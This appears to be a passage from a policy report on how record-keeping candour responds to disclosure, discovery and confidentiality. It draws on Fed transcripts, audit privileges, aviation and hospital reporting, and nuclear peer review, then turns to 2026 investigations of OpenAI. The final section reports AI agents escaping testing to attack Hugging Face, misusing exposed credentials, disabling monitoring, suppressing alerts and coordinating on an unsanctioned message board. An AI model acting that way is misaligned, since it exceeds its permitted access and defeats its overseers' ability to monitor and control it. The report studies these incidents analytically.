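Members may have continued to disagree when they were not being taped. Calomiris (2020) argues that they now settle potentially embarrassing disagreements before the meeting, and cites their voting records as evidence. His figures imply that Federal Reserve governors dissented 204 times from 1957 to 1993 but only four times in the following 20 years, when the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks dissented 72 times. Governors work in Washington in the same building as the chairman, and one former governor recalled that Greenspan used to visit each of them the week before a meeting to explain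 which way he was leaning.

The transcripts are unlikely to be the only reason, since the committee already published its votes. Private conversations also do not account for the results of Hansen and colleagues, which became stronger when the analysis excluded every governor except Greenspan. But anyone reading only the transcripts would miss anything the members had agreed beforehand.

The Bank of England has tried to get the benefits of publication without the drawbacks. Its rate-setting committee argued freely on the first day of its meetings and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. An AI developer's safety committee could face the same trade-off. If it expected outsiders to read its discussions, it might hear better-prepared presentations but fewer awkward questions from junior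 members.

### Government files

Britain's Freedom of Information Act has given people a general right to request government records since January 2005, subject to exemptions. Some former ministers and senior officials have complained that civil servants write less down as a result.

*The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), by Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover, found little evidence of a general chilling effect on what officials recorded. It relied largely on interviews with officials, along with a survey of people who had made requests and a study of press coverage. Some officials described writing more cautiously, but others thought lacking a record when they needed one was worse than having to release it.

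Interviews are not a very reliable way to find out whether officials record less because of Britain's Freedom of Information Act. Officials who deliberately leave something out of a file have a reason to deny it, and those who resent the act have a reason to exaggerate its harm. The act's effects are also hard to separate from older habits. Lord Butler's review of intelligence on Iraq's weapons criticised the informality of Tony Blair's government in July 2004, before the public could make requests under the act. A parliamentary committee reviewed the act in 2012 and could not conclude with any certainty that it had produced a chilling effect.

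*Freedom of Information* (2009), edited by Andrew Flinn and Harriet Jones, collects essays on whether open access will lead to empty archives. It is more useful for understanding how records might disappear than for estimating how many have. A direct test would compare similar files from before and after 2005. Britain generally transfers government records to the National Archives after 20 years, so historians should increasingly be able to make that comparison.

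### Board minutes in Delaware

Delaware's courts have given companies a reason to keep good records of board meetings. Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated there. Section 220 of the state's corporation law lets shareholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, inspect a company's books and records before deciding whether to sue.

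In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir Technologies* (2019), an investor in the data company Palantir sought emails about changes to an agreement that had given the investor rights to information. The Delaware Supreme Court granted access because Palantir had conducted the relevant business informally by email. It added that companies that document their decisions in minutes, resolutions and official letters can usually satisfy shareholders with those documents alone. A board could therefore keep its emails out of an inspection by writing proper minutes.

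This protection ends when a lawsuit reaches discovery, where the emails become available as usual. Proper minutes also don't have to be candid, since they can leave out a director's objections.

A 2021 ruling about Boeing made it riskier for boards to leave safety discussions out of their minutes. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. The shareholders had first used section 220 to get the board's records, which showed no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular discussion of it. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claim proceed, reasoning that if the minutes did not mention a discussion of safety, she could infer that none had taken place. Judges must read the facts in the plaintiffs' favour at that stage, and she did not decide whether the directors were liable. The case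 later settled for $237.5 million.

After the ruling, minutes showing that the board seriously discussed safety could be a director's best defence, if the board acted on what it heard.

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed what shareholders can inspect. The amended section 220 defines books and records as a list of mainly formal documents, such as minutes and the materials given to directors. Emails normally fall outside the list. If a company has no minutes, a court may order it to produce their functional equivalent. Shareholders can also get other specific records if they show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

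A board therefore still takes a risk if it keeps no minutes, but it is probably safer than before if it keeps thin ones, because shareholders will find it harder to get the emails that would show what the minutes left out. Shareholders can still ask a court to draw an inference like the one Zurn drew about Boeing.

These rulings and amendments give boards incentives but don't show how boards have responded. If researchers found that minutes mentioned safety more often after the Boeing ruling, they would still need to find out whether directors were spending more time on safety or company secretaries were recording it more carefully.

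### What changed besides the record

The table shows which effects researchers measured in each setting. "Decisions" means the conduct the records describe, such as claiming a tax benefit or setting an interest rate.

| Setting | New reader | Quantity | Tone or content | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company tax reserves | A regulator, in confidence | Smaller reserves | Not measured | No fall in doubtful tax claims |
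| Federal Reserve meetings | The public, after five years | More words, but fewer statements and questions | More numbers, less dissent | Not measured |
| British government files | Anyone who makes a request | Officials' impressions | Officials' impressions | Not measured |
| Delaware boards | Shareholders | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

None of this research compares what the same people write for a regulator with what they write for an opponent in court, so it cannot show which reader discourages candour more.

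Only the tax studies compare a record with the conduct it describes. If the IRS had looked only at companies' reserves, it might have concluded that its new form had made them more cautious about tax. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it relied on the number of severe entries in developers' risk registers. That number could fall because the models had become safer or because staff had started to rate the same hazards as moderate. To tell the difference, the regulator would need information from outside the register, such as its own test results.

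## Do promises of confidentiality or leniency produce more candid reporting?

If people write less candidly because they fear certain readers, withholding the records from those readers should restore some candour, and so should promising not to punish people for what they report. American judges have argued about confidentiality for more than fifty years, mostly without evidence. Regulators and industries have tried both approaches in environmental law, aviation, medicine and nuclear power.

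### A privilege for self-criticism

Frank Bredice died at Doctors Hospital in Washington in December 1966. His estate sued for malpractice and asked for the minutes of any staff meeting about his death. The hospital had to review deaths, complications and mistaken diagnoses regularly to keep its accreditation, and its doctors understood that what they said in these reviews was confidential.

In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to order the hospital to produce the minutes of its staff meetings. Judge Corcoran thought that opening the meetings to discovery "would result in terminating such deliberations", because doctors would not offer criticism that a lawyer could later use against a colleague. One doctor had testified, but the opinion cites no evidence of how doctors had behaved where such minutes were open to discovery.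 A plaintiff could still obtain the minutes in extraordinary circumstances.

Lawyers call this the privilege for self-critical analysis. Unlike attorney-client privilege, it does not require a lawyer's involvement, so a company could in theory protect a frank safety review and still send it to every engineer who needed it. *Block Island Fishing, Inc* (2018), a federal ruling from Massachusetts, notes that district courts now most often apply a four-part test. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* sets out the conditions:

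1. The information comes from the company's critical analysis of itself.
2. The public has a strong interest in the free flow of that type of information.
3. Discovery would reduce the flow.
4. The company expected the document to stay confidential and has kept it so.

Most claims fail. The third condition concerns behaviour, and judges have usually assessed it by reasoning about incentives. The leading example is the Ninth Circuit's *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Kevin Dowling, a cruise ship's first mate, injured his back when he slipped on the deck. He blamed oil from a leaking fitting that guided the mooring lines. The company gave him redacted excerpts from the minutes of four meetings of the ship's safety committee and withheld the rest of the minutes. A jury found for the company.

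The appeals court ordered a new trial and told the company to produce the minutes. It held that even if the privilege exists, it does not cover voluntary, routine safety reviews done before an accident. The court expected companies to keep holding such reviews because they want to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for danger. It pointed out that car makers still reviewed the safety of their products after a memo weighing costs had exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. The judges also found it hard to see why anyone would collect information about hazards on a ship and then keep it secret.

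The car makers' case shows that companies keep reviewing safety, but not that they do so frankly. General Motors, for example, gave its engineers a list of words to avoid.

The Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic to investigations after an accident, when a lawsuit is a real prospect. It did not disagree with an earlier ruling that protected the opinions and recommendations in a railway's accident report. It also thought it might be unfair to make a company give its opponent damaging assessments that the government had required it to write. An AI developer might try that argument to protect the assessments behind its California filings.

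The U.S. Supreme Court had already questioned the chilling effect in *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990). Rosalie Tung, an associate professor, complained of discrimination after the university denied her tenure. The commission, a federal agency, subpoenaed her file and those of five men who had received tenure. The university objected that academics would write less candid assessments of their colleagues if the agency could read them.

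The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the agency. It thought Congress was better placed to create such a privilege. Congress had given the agency broad access to employers' records and made it a crime for its staff to publish what they found before a case began. The Court also called the feared harm to academic freedom "speculative". It accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but suggested that others "may simply ground their evaluations in specific examples". Newer members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee later seemed to respond similarly.

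Tung's case involved a regulator with a duty of secrecy, while Bredice's estate and Dowling were private plaintiffs. According to a footnote in *Dowling*, another appeals court had refused to apply the privilege when a government agency sought the documents. Even where courts accept the privilege, it may not stop a regulator from obtaining the documents.

Some claims succeed. Riker Danzig's *New Jersey lags in protecting audit confidentiality* (2016) describes a 1994 federal court decision in Florida that protected a company's environmental audit, and Foley & Lardner cite an American Airlines case. But protection this uncertain is unlikely to reassure anyone deciding how frankly to write. Companies have had more success asking legislatures and regulators for firmer promises.

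### What the promises cover

Confidentiality keeps a document from certain readers, while leniency reduces the punishment for what it reveals. The main American programmes combine the two differently.

| Programme | Who or what it protects | Who reads the reports | What outsiders can still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| State environmental audit laws, from 1993 | The company's audit, its money, or both | The company, and the state if the company discloses a violation | Records that other laws require |
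| Federal environmental audit policy, 1995 | The company, from part of a fine | The Environmental Protection Agency | The disclosure and the records behind it |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, 1976 | The person who reports, from fines and suspension | NASA, then anyone once it has removed the names | Other evidence of the event, such as radar data |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, 2005 | The hospital's analysis, and the jobs of staff who report | An outside patient safety organisation | Medical records and reports that state law requires |
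| Nuclear industry peer reports, from 1979 | The operator, from publicity | Other operators, and in part the regulator | Event reports that the regulator publishes |

Immunity for a company may do little to protect its staff. An engineer whose employer escapes a fine can still lose her job over the mistake she reported. By contrast, a pilot whose licence is safe may speak freely about a problem that embarrasses her airline.

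Most confidentiality rules protect analysis but not the underlying facts. The trial judge in Dowling's case tried to apply this distinction by letting Dowling ask witnesses for objective evidence about the leaking fitting, but not "delve into the minds of the safety committee members". The appeals court thought Dowling also needed to know whether the company had regarded the leak as dangerous and whether it had told anyone to repair it. Staff most want to keep their opinions private, but those opinions are often the best evidence of negligence.

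### Environmental audits

A company that audits its own compliance with environmental law may find problems it can fix, but it also creates a record of its violations. In the early 1990s, regulators fined several companies that had reported violations the authorities might never have found. Oregon passed the first audit privilege law in 1993, and by 2001 half the states had some kind of audit or self-policing policy (Stafford 2005, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*). Privilege laws keep audit reports out of court proceedings, while immunity laws cancel penalties for violations that a company finds, reports and corrects.

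The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these laws and in 1995 offered lower fines instead. Its fines have two parts: one recovers what the company gained by breaking the law, and the "gravity" part punishes the violation. The EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and meets some other conditions. It waives 75% of the gravity part if the company found the violation some other way but meets the remaining conditions. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that may cause serious harm, so it gives companies no incentive to disclose some of the worst violations.

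Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's self-audit policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the agency found through its normal enforcement.

| | Disclosed by companies | Found by the EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
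| Average proposed fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases, $527,236 in civil court cases |

The telephone company GTE alone disclosed 511 failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. But paperwork violations still predominated when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only one violation per case, so a few large cases do not explain the pattern.

Their most interesting explanation is that the discount itself favours minor offences. Suppose a company would face a fine F, a share x of it is the gravity part, and the EPA has a probability p of finding the violation unaided. If the company confesses, it pays F(1 − x). If it stays silent, it expects to pay pF. Confessing is therefore cheaper when

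x > 1 − p

A company that expects a 10% chance of getting caught should confess only if the gravity part is more than 90% of the fine, whatever the fine's total size. At GTE it was 98%. The EPA waived $2.38 million and charged $52,264, because the company had saved so little by not filing its notices. A factory that had saved a lot by not replacing its pollution controls would get a much smaller discount. If gravity made up half its fine, it should confess only if it thought the EPA would probably find out.

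Pfaff and Sanchirico also consider other explanations. Paperwork violations may be easier to find, or companies may confess to small offences to draw attention away from large ones. Private lawsuits may also matter, since they are more likely to follow a disclosed emission than a late form that the company has since filed. In that case, a regulator's promise of leniency would fail to encourage disclosure because it would not stop others from suing.

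The figures could also understate how useful the policy was. A company that audits its factories, repairs a serious leak and tells nobody has done what the policy was meant to encourage, but it does not appear in the data.

The pattern seems to have lasted. By 2018, companies were making about 545 disclosures a year through the EPA's online system, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018). More than half involved violations of the emergency-planning law, which mainly requires companies to tell the authorities what chemicals they hold. The same law accounted for 72% of the violations in Pfaff and Sanchirico's sample.

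Researchers have studied whether companies behaved better under the state laws. Stafford followed about 9,500 facilities that produced or managed large amounts of hazardous waste from 1992 to 2001. She estimated that, with the federal policy already in force, a state privilege law lowered a typical facility's chance of a violation from 18% to 15%. The federal policy had no clear effect of its own in most regions. But she could count only violations that inspectors had found, and privilege may make violations harder to find. She also had no data on which facilities had carried out audits.

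Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied toxic emissions instead, using data by industry and state from 1989 to 2003. States with privilege laws had fewer inspections and less pollution than their model would otherwise predict. Sweeping immunity had the opposite effect, which they attribute to companies taking less care when they could report violations without penalty. The published version of their study (2013) reached the same conclusion. If they are right, protecting a company's internal records is safer than granting it immunity for violations.

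Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, had data on audits at facilities owned by S&P 500 companies. Neither privilege laws nor immunity laws had a statistically significant effect on whether companies audited themselves. Facilities that conducted audits were more likely to comply with the Clean Air Act, but privilege laws were associated with worse compliance.

This is hard to reconcile with the other two studies. The three studies cover different laws, facilities and measures, and states did not adopt privilege at random. Even if privilege did not lead to more audits, it could have reduced pollution by making them more candid, but none of these researchers compared the contents of the audits.

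*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But an earlier working paper by Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean records, not at those with a history of problems. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every company that disclosed violations would therefore relax it at some facilities that still need it.

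Companies also have reason to doubt the promises. In a 2021 air pollution case, a federal court in Texas refused to apply the state's audit privilege, relying heavily on the EPA's opposition to such laws, according to Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits*. Although the EPA has offered leniency for thirty years, *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy*, a law firm's guide from 2025, still suggests that companies have lawyers manage their audits so that attorney-client privilege will cover the findings.

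### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were wary of confiding in an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

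Controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report too. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions before they remove names and other identifying details. They then publish many of the reports in a database and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities with the names attached.

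Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA can still rule that a pilot broke a regulation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported the event to NASA within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

NASA has received more than two million reports and gets roughly 100,000 a year. People evidently trust the scheme, but the total is weaker evidence of candour than it seems. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude has a strong reason to file a report, because it protects her if a controller noticed. She has less reason to report a reckless decision that nobody saw, and the immunity does not cover deliberate violations. NASA also cautions that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common the problem is.

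In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and guaranteed them confidentiality and freedom from punishment for what they reported. In the first year Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, a more serious kind of incident, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Such incidents are unlikely to have tripled in a year, so at least part of the rise probably reflects fuller reporting. But the protections may not explain the whole increase, because the law also required controllers to report.

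US airlines also run their own schemes, in which a pilot reports to a committee of the airline, the FAA and usually the pilots' union. The FAA sees the reports early, and relies on its promise of leniency to keep pilots reporting. Courts have disagreed about whether crash victims' families can see the reports. A federal court in Florida protected American Airlines' reports in 1997 after a crash near Cali, Colombia, but a Kentucky court refused to protect Comair's in 2008.

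Leniency for an airline carries a different risk from leniency for a pilot, which is that the regulator may learn of a violation and let it continue. The FAA normally waives the fine if an airline discloses a violation, stops it and corrects the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without required inspections for fuselage cracks. It then kept flying some of them for more than a week with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor, who did not ground them. Inspections later found cracks in six. The public learned of this only after two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress, and Southwest paid $7.5 million in 2009 to settle the matter.

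### Hospitals

Like *Bredice*, laws in nearly every state protect hospitals' reviews of their doctors' work. These laws vary, and federal courts do not always honour them. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. It recommended that Congress protect reports about errors, which Congress did in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

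Under the act, a hospital can send error reports and its analysis of them to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that compares reports from many hospitals and advises them. Material the hospital assembles for this purpose is privileged in state and federal proceedings, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases. The act also forbids the hospital from punishing an employee who reports in good faith.

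Patients' records, bills and anything the hospital keeps for another purpose remain open to discovery. If a nurse gives ten times the intended dose, the patient's lawyer can read about the dose in the medical record, but probably not the hospital's conclusion that the ward was short of staff.

Hospitals have tried to extend the act's protection to incident reports that state law requires by putting them into the protected system. The supreme courts of Kentucky (2014) and Florida (2017) held that the act does not protect such reports, and the federal health department took a similar view in 2016. Otherwise, hospitals could have used a law meant to produce new information to hide information the state was already entitled to.

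The best evidence on reporting comes from the health department's inspector general, whose reviewers searched the medical records of a sample of Medicare patients for harm, then checked whether hospitals' incident-reporting systems had captured it. The systems had captured only 14% of the harm these patients suffered in October 2008, just before the first patient safety organisations were approved. The usual explanation was that staff had not considered the event reportable. More confidentiality would not lead a nurse to report an infection that seemed like an ordinary complication.

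By 2019 about 59% of general hospitals were working with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. Hospitals had become better at noticing harm, perhaps partly because of electronic records, but a review of stays in October 2018 found that they still missed about half of it. Reviewers found harm in 27% of Medicare patients in 2008 and 25% in 2018, so the rate seems to have changed little. The 2008 and 2018 figures come from somewhat different methods and do not compare hospitals inside and outside the scheme, so they cannot isolate the act's effect, but they make it hard to argue that confidentiality greatly improved patient safety.

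### Nuclear plants

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other plants inspect each plant roughly every two years, and INPO gives the operator a confidential grade. The industry's insurer considers the grade when setting premiums. A serious accident at any plant could also turn the public against all operators, so each has a strong interest in its competitors' safety.

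INPO also circulates reports on equipment failures and mistakes, and gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that it not publish them. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, requested these reports under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), a majority of the full D.C. Circuit ruled that the commission could withhold the reports.

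The majority held that business information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. For information the government had compelled, the court kept its older, stricter test, which required the agency to show that disclosure would probably make such information harder to obtain in future or substantially harm the company's competitive position. Critical Mass objected that the commission could have demanded the reports. The majority replied that the commission had not done so and that the act did not require it to. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented and would have kept the older test for both kinds of information.

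The decision gave a regulator that wanted candid material a reason to request it rather than order it, since the public could more easily obtain material that a company had been ordered to produce. The Supreme Court reduced this difference in 2019, when it ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that agencies do not have to show substantial competitive harm to withhold confidential commercial information. Neither decision prevents an opposing party in a lawsuit from seeking the company's own copy.

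Nuclear plant operators must report specified failures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, usually within 60 days, and the commission publishes these reports. A local resident can therefore read that a pump failed, but the visiting engineers' opinion of the plant's managers stays within the industry.

American reactors became more reliable. In the early 1980s, a typical reactor shut down automatically several times a year because of a fault. By the late 1990s, this happened less than once a year. INPO's defenders give its frank inspections much of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. No group of plants stayed outside INPO for comparison.

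The system also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing the plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's visitors nor the NRC's inspectors at the plant had caught it. In 2006 the operator, FirstEnergy, agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid.

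## What has happened at AI developers whose records were demanded?

When OpenAI answers a state attorney general, it has no protection comparable to that of pilots and hospitals, as California's lawsuit of November 2026 showed. The evidence on how AI developers have responded to demands for their records is recent, mostly about OpenAI, and largely from people in dispute with the company.

### The demands on OpenAI

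In June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 42 states subpoenaed the company for records on its advertising, its handling of health data and how ChatGPT treats minors and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

The attack in July led to more demands. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were seeking an explanation. The states also told OpenAI not to destroy evidence, according to Park's *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*. Such a demand makes deleting old records risky, but staff can still write fewer new ones.

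Alabama's subpoena followed on 24 August. It defines the intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post about it, and three of its 16 requests cite that post. OpenAI had mentioned, for example, that its models had found exposed credentials and used them on other online services, so the Alabama Attorney General asked for all materials about such cases. Another request quotes a Reuters report that a model had left notes for future versions of itself. OpenAI must also produce materials about any concerns that it lacked policies for testing models safely. It must give contact details, such as a home or business address, for each employee who had complained about testing.

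Holtzclaw (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. He served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later.

### California's allegations and OpenAI's reply

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena and gave the state only public material and a few dozen redacted external communications, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI had given the state none of its internal risk records by the time the state sued. No court has tested these allegations.

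OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had constructively shared information with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. In remarks quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also objected that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. In those remarks, he did not dispute the figure of more than 80 losses of control or explain the redactions.

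OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it withheld anything from California as privileged, though it has claimed privilege elsewhere, including in the dispute over its deleted books. It may have had other reasons for the redactions. Describing an unfixed security hole would help attackers, and some messages may have contained confidential details about the organisations its agents got into. Companies also commonly negotiate a subpoena's scope and hand over documents in batches, so a thin response after 47 days may not have been the last.

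Vinyas (2026) offers a less charitable reading in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong that summarizes the complaint. Vinyas finds it hard to believe that OpenAI's public posts about transparency are in good faith if the company really did stonewall the investigation. But a company can sincerely want people to know about an incident and still resist handing over its engineers' messages, because it can check a blog post before publishing it, while the messages have already been written.

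The number of incidents is the most specific thing OpenAI is known to have told the state, and the press soon reported it. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes a statement in which Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint lists similar attacks that OpenAI and others have identified since July, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases of health information and an attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

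Bonta also used OpenAI's silence against it, arguing that nobody knows the true extent of its violations because it has not been transparent. In effect, he was inviting the public to infer that the undisclosed information was damaging. So although another developer might conclude that OpenAI should have kept the number to itself, withholding it could also have drawn criticism.

### OpenAI's own words

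The table lists some of the company's own statements that Bonta uses against it.

| What OpenAI had said | What Bonta argues |
|---|---|
| Its Preparedness Framework called for continuous, robust monitoring | OpenAI did not follow its own policy |
| It tested models in secure environments and monitored them | This misled customers and the public |
| It had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade | It knew about the danger |
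| It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | Its monitoring had alarming gaps |
| It had lost control of its agents more than 80 times | The attack was not an isolated incident |

California Attorney General Bonta also cites two findings that OpenAI published after receiving his subpoena. In early October, the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control.

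None of this evidence depends on a candid internal email. Unlike the SEC in the SolarWinds case, Bonta could contrast OpenAI's public assurances with the company's later disclosures, so blander internal writing would have done little to weaken this complaint. OpenAI could have reduced its legal exposure by promising less, which would have harmed nobody, or by publishing fewer findings about its failures, which would have deprived other developers of useful warnings.

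California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. But it could count many more violations, for instance by treating misleading statements separately, and giving up profits could cost OpenAI far more.

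The lawsuit also lets the state seek OpenAI's internal records through discovery, and a judge can rule on any claim of privilege. Other states may want the same records. Vinyas notes that Florida, Texas and a group of eight states have also sued OpenAI, mostly on behalf of ChatGPT users, whereas California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the general public as the victims. A hostile reader is probably much more likely to obtain an OpenAI engineer's message about testing than a year ago. OpenAI is therefore a good place to check whether AI developers' staff become guarded when outsiders demand their records.

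### The dismissed researchers

On 1 October, the day after California served its subpoena, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Neither side appears to have blamed the subpoena. The dispute is about discipline for sharing or handling information, and no one has said publicly that a regulator had asked for that information.

Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was discussing with other companies how to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

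OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose details or link the dismissals to METR.

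The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies the company was still writing during the investigation, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. By their account, Wang had asked the IT department to remove her access to an executive's email but still had it when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

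Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, in person but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. If so, there may be no document that could confirm what the company told him. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation.

The letter claims that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal in September could lead to dismissal in October, everyone at OpenAI must guess what is allowed. This could plausibly reduce candour, because an employee who doesn't know which conversations the rules allow may avoid permitted ones, particularly when her job is at stake.

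But the letter is weak evidence that OpenAI's staff are writing less. The former employees who wrote it described other people's fears and gave no example of a warning that someone had kept back. They also had an interest in showing that their dismissals had done harm. Even if their former colleagues became afraid to talk to outside evaluators, they may have kept writing frankly to each other. Some may have written more, since an employee who needs permission to share a document is safer getting it by email.

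The dismissals could still affect how staff respond to subpoenas. An engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs may worry more about appearing on Alabama's list of people who complained about testing. California's whistleblower law might not reassure her, because it does not cover conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR.

### Brockman's diary

A private lawsuit has exposed more of OpenAI's internal writing than any regulator is known to have obtained. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later left, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had broken their promise to run it as a non-profit. Discovery in *Musk v. OpenAI* produced years of emails and text messages, along with the private diary of Greg Brockman, the company's president.

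In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his diary that he did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because that would be a lie if they converted to a for-profit company three months later. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited his notes in January 2026 when she ruled that a jury should hear the case. OpenAI responded in a blog post, *The truth Elon left out*, saying that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary selectively.

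These diary entries are about the company's structure, so they are not internal risk records. But they record Brockman's thinking before he had made up his mind, which is also what makes a candid risk record valuable. They also show the danger of such writing, because a reader can't easily tell from one entry whether the writer still believed it a week later. Discovery reached the diary even though Brockman had written it for himself.

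Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was deposed in the same case in October 2025. He testified that in 2023 he had sent some of the directors a 52-page memo criticising Sam Altman, the chief executive. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, but Musk's lawyers had a copy and questioned him about it.

Sutskever chose a channel that would limit who could read his document, and few such cases at AI developers are documented. He did so before Musk sued, and was worried about a leak rather than a subpoena. Despite that worry, he put his criticisms in writing at length.

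There seems to be no public evidence that Brockman or his colleagues changed how they write after the diary became public. If Brockman had stopped keeping a diary, outsiders would probably not know.

### Continued openness

AI developers have also published a good deal about their failures while under investigation. OpenAI brought in METR after the Hugging Face attack, and METR published its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, in late August, after Alabama and the other states had started making demands. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Bonta's complaint uses the same figures.

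METR had considerable access for an outside evaluator. To study what the agents had planned and why, it needed records of their reasoning and their messages to each other, as well as OpenAI's description of the attack. In their letter, the researchers describe close communication with METR as essential to building trust.

But the report mainly concerned the agents, whose software recorded what they did. METR could learn a great deal from that record even if OpenAI's engineers had become very guarded. It would have needed the engineers' messages, or interviews with them, to find out whether an engineer had warned that the testing environment was insecure.

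OpenAI was also under pressure to explain itself because Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, so the public would have known about the attack even if OpenAI had said nothing. A developer can more easily stay silent about a near miss that never leaves its own computers.

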